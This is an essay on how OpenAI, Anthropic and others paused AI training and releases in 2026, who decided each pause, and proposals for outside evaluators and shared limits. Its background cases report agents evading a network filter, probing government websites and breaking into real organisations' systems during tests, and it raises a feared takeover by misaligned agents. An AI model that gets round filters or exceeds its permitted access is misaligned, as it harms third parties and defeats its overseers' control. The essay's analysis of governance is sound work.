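OpenAI stopped much more in September, when it paused training, evaluation and any use of tools for its most capable models. Accounts of the trigger differ. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's own report, dated it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI reacted within days to a single event if the first account is right, but after several warnings if the second is.

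OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or who has to be confident. The company has since introduced safety cases, which it says slow down releases but make it more confident about going ahead.

A week after the trigger that OpenAI reported, the company also withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

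This case resembles the password incident most closely, because a model that tries harder to finish its work is also more likely to treat a limit as an obstacle. It also has the clearest evidence that people inside the company objected before the decision. But Beaumont's report doesn't establish whether the researchers could have stopped the release themselves or had to persuade someone who could. Stopping also caused relatively little disruption, since no customers depended on the model yet.

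### Anthropic's pledge and its pauses

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

One argument for the change is that a pause achieves less if an equally dangerous rival keeps going. But if two companies are level and both adopt the new rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if both believe their models are dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

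After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. On 31 August it announced that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks.

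Four cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 35,000. If the committee's model misbehaved that rarely, the 1,800 tests suggested for its restart would have only a 5% chance of catching it. The comparison isn't exact, because Claude could break into real systems only when a test environment gave it internet access, so the rate among those runs must have been higher. Still, a few thousand tests could easily have missed what the search found, so the seven members have good reason to search old logs as well as run new tests.

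In November Anthropic took three further steps, which some news reports conflated. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect misuse. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the delay in training from the pause in releases.

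Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced all this in an essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph on pretraining, which begins "We recently decided" but doesn't identify the person or committee that made the decision. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed events the company could no longer ignore. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but the paragraph doesn't specify what progress would be enough.

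Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, besides the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Moving staff may be a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay, because those people won't be building the next model when training starts.

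When Anthropic announced the delay, its shares had been trading for less than two weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours, unconfirmed by the company, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But the rise counts against the claim that a listed company can't announce a delay without losing its investors.

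Many people who worry about AI thought Anthropic had done too little. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the company's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that a company which races to set an example also draws others into the race. METR gave the critics some support when it estimated, from internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

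### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Only one of these stops came from outside the company. In June 2026, soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users for part of the month.

Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, the withdrawal went further than the order. A company that can't reliably tell its users apart can obey a narrow order only by stopping access broadly, so it makes sense to build the ability to distinguish users before it is needed. The case also shows that a government can stop a model already in use, which none of the company frameworks allows an outside evaluator to do.

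### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | What stopped, and for how long | Who decided | Who allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Loss of trust in Altman | No model; Altman was out for five days | Four of six directors | Negotiators, after staff threatened to leave |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Some training, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | The company | Unclear |
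| GPT-6 Astra | The highest rating for hacking ability | Public access to that ability, with no end date | The company | No full release |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An agent evading a filter, or earlier probing of government sites | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | The company | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns | The October release | The company | Unclear |
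| Anthropic, August 2026 | Break-ins during evaluations | Riskier training environments, for several weeks | The company | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Pretraining, for at least six weeks; general releases, until misuse detection improves | "We", in Amodei's essay | Anthropic reviews the training delay in January |
| Claude Fable 5 | A government order | Two models, for part of June | The US government; Anthropic widened the stop | Unclear |

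An "unclear" entry means that outsiders can't tell whether the people who ended a pause were the ones who had wanted to avoid it. Someone may still have been in charge. The company may have a record that it hasn't published, or reporters may not have asked.

Published accounts of most of the 2026 cases attribute the decision to a company and give no vote count or record of who disagreed. For two years, OpenAI's board committee has had the power to delay a release, but these accounts don't show that it used that power for either version of Astra. It may have done so privately, or its existence may have made executives more careful. The seven members could improve on this by publishing their vote count and a short summary of the minority's reasons.

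### Whether one company can stop alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped on their own, which disproves the usual objection to a pause, that no company can stop alone. The more serious objection is that a company can stop only itself, and only briefly before a rival overtakes it. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would use up almost half its lead in a six-week pause.

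The benefit of a pause depends on which danger the company fears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose such an attack would cost $200 billion and a six-week pause costs the company $10 billion, whether or not the danger is real. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of the attack times the loss averted exceeds $10 billion. If the agents would be the company's own, so that pausing averts the whole loss, the action threshold is 10/200, or 5%. If the agents could come from any of several companies, and one company's pause averts only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 10/20, or 50%. If all the leading companies paused and this averted nine-tenths of the loss, the threshold would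 fall to 10/180, or about 5.6%.

So the reply is a good argument against a pause meant to protect the world from AI built by anyone, but a weak one in the password case, where the committee mainly fears its own model.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the September pause created a real competitive disadvantage. They cited it as an example of how hard it is to be cautious without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

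That uncertainty can keep two companies running even when both would rather stop. Suppose a pause brings each company 4 points of safety, costs it 6 points if its rival continues, and costs only 1 if its rival pauses too. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, the company should pause when

6 × (1 − q) + 1 × q < 4

which means when q is above 40%. If each puts the chance at 30%, both carry on, although each would have been 3 points better off if both had paused. If they could check on each other, the same two companies would stop. A company should also stop regardless of its rivals once the pause is worth more than 6 points to it.

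Financial commitments make it harder for an AI company to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that, over eleven months, Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion, many with commitments lasting years. The company would have to keep paying some of those bills during a pause.

### Common limits and outside checks

The chief executives and scientists of both companies now argue for shared rules. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. As *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports, he would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next,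 then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is attractive because companies can compare it across models, provided they all use the same test text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. But it measures ability, and two models could have the same perplexity while only one of them violates its limits. It therefore makes more sense as a trigger for closer review than as a measure of danger. OpenAI has published how its own models' perplexity has changed, even though competitors could use that information. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend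 mainly on how well people can monitor a model.

The most prominent shared commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. News reports described its main elements as internal controls, a committee of each company's board, and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

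A board committee could help by giving someone above the chief executive a duty to look at safety, although OpenAI already had such a committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules, but if those rules only commit the company to "consider" a pause, it could carry on with a dangerous model and still pass the audit. The accord would do more if the companies also rewrote the vague parts of their frameworks.

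In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies go further and let outside evaluators work among their staff, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Altman promised the same "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

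Apollo's terms show how much such access can vary. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

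Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that the assessors have very narrow access and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. I think the restriction on conversations is the most serious, because an employee who doubts a colleague's safety claims may stay silent if management will be told.

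Amodei also wants laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes measures including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Mathur reports that regulators could block internal training or use as well as commercial releases. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own, much shorter than the one it asks Congress to require, presumably because a longer wait would put it at a greater disadvantage while its rivals had none.

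Amodei still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he expects great benefits from powerful AI and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He wants the US to seek agreement with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, wants a halt. In 2025 its researchers proposed that governments build an *off switch*: the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and use. Governments would have to know where the specialised chips are and concentrate them in data centres that inspectors can monitor. Governments could build all this before deciding whether to use it, so the proposal is useful even to people who don't yet favour a halt.

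An off switch would answer the objection that a rival will carry on, if the rival's government takes part. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites in 1987, so rivals can sometimes verify an agreement. Chips are harder to track, because there are far more of them and companies use them for many harmless purposes. Whoever controlled the switch would also have enormous power over the economy. The switch would take years to build, so it can't help a committee that has to vote this week.

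### People who think the pauses unnecessary

Some in the industry think slowing down is the wrong response. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe one group that wants companies to get the engineering right internally and independent evaluators to check it, as auditors check accounts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta itself had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

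Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces Brivael Le Pogam's sharper objection to Amodei's proposals. Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei thinks a great deal about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to shape the rules, because they can afford the lawyers, and to use them to keep smaller competitors out. Both are good reasons to limit a regulator's powers and let courts review its decisions, but neither is an argument against a company pausing its own training for two weeks.

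Google's releases are the closest thing to a test of carrying on. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding models back. Yet Google had had a similar failure in May, when Gemini hacked into three companies during a test of its abilities, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed the incident in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

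Even if nothing goes wrong at Google over the next few months, that can't show that its rivals paused needlessly, though people will say it does. Suppose running such models without a pause carried a 5% chance of serious harm. That would justify a pause if failing to make a necessary one is 99 times as bad as making a needless one, yet Google would still have a 95% chance of avoiding serious harm. Months without harm would therefore lower the estimate of the danger only a little.

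Amodei partly agrees with the sceptics about the past. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn a lot from current models. His argument closely resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause, and it depends on companies using the extra weeks for that research.

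### What can be learned about committees

Almost everything known about the 2026 stops comes from the companies that made them, whose executives had investors, employees and legislators to reassure, though METR and the UN panel have checked parts of the record. Outsiders know even less about meetings where a company considered stopping but decided to continue, because nobody announces them. If committees voted to continue in 50 such meetings and were right in 49, the public would hear only about the one that ended badly.

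There is also no comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic differed in their models, incidents and commercial positions as well as in who made the decision, so a better outcome at one wouldn't show that its committee was better. There are also too few cases for a firm conclusion. If a good committee cut the chance of a serious incident after each decision from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 435 decisions with such a committee and 435 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and the table has eight cases in all.

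The cases show that leading companies can stop some of their most valuable work for weeks and survive, and that outsiders often can't find out who made them stop or who let them resume. Companies could allow a fairer comparison later by recording decisions to continue as carefully as decisions to stop, including the probability of danger that each member wrote down before the vote.
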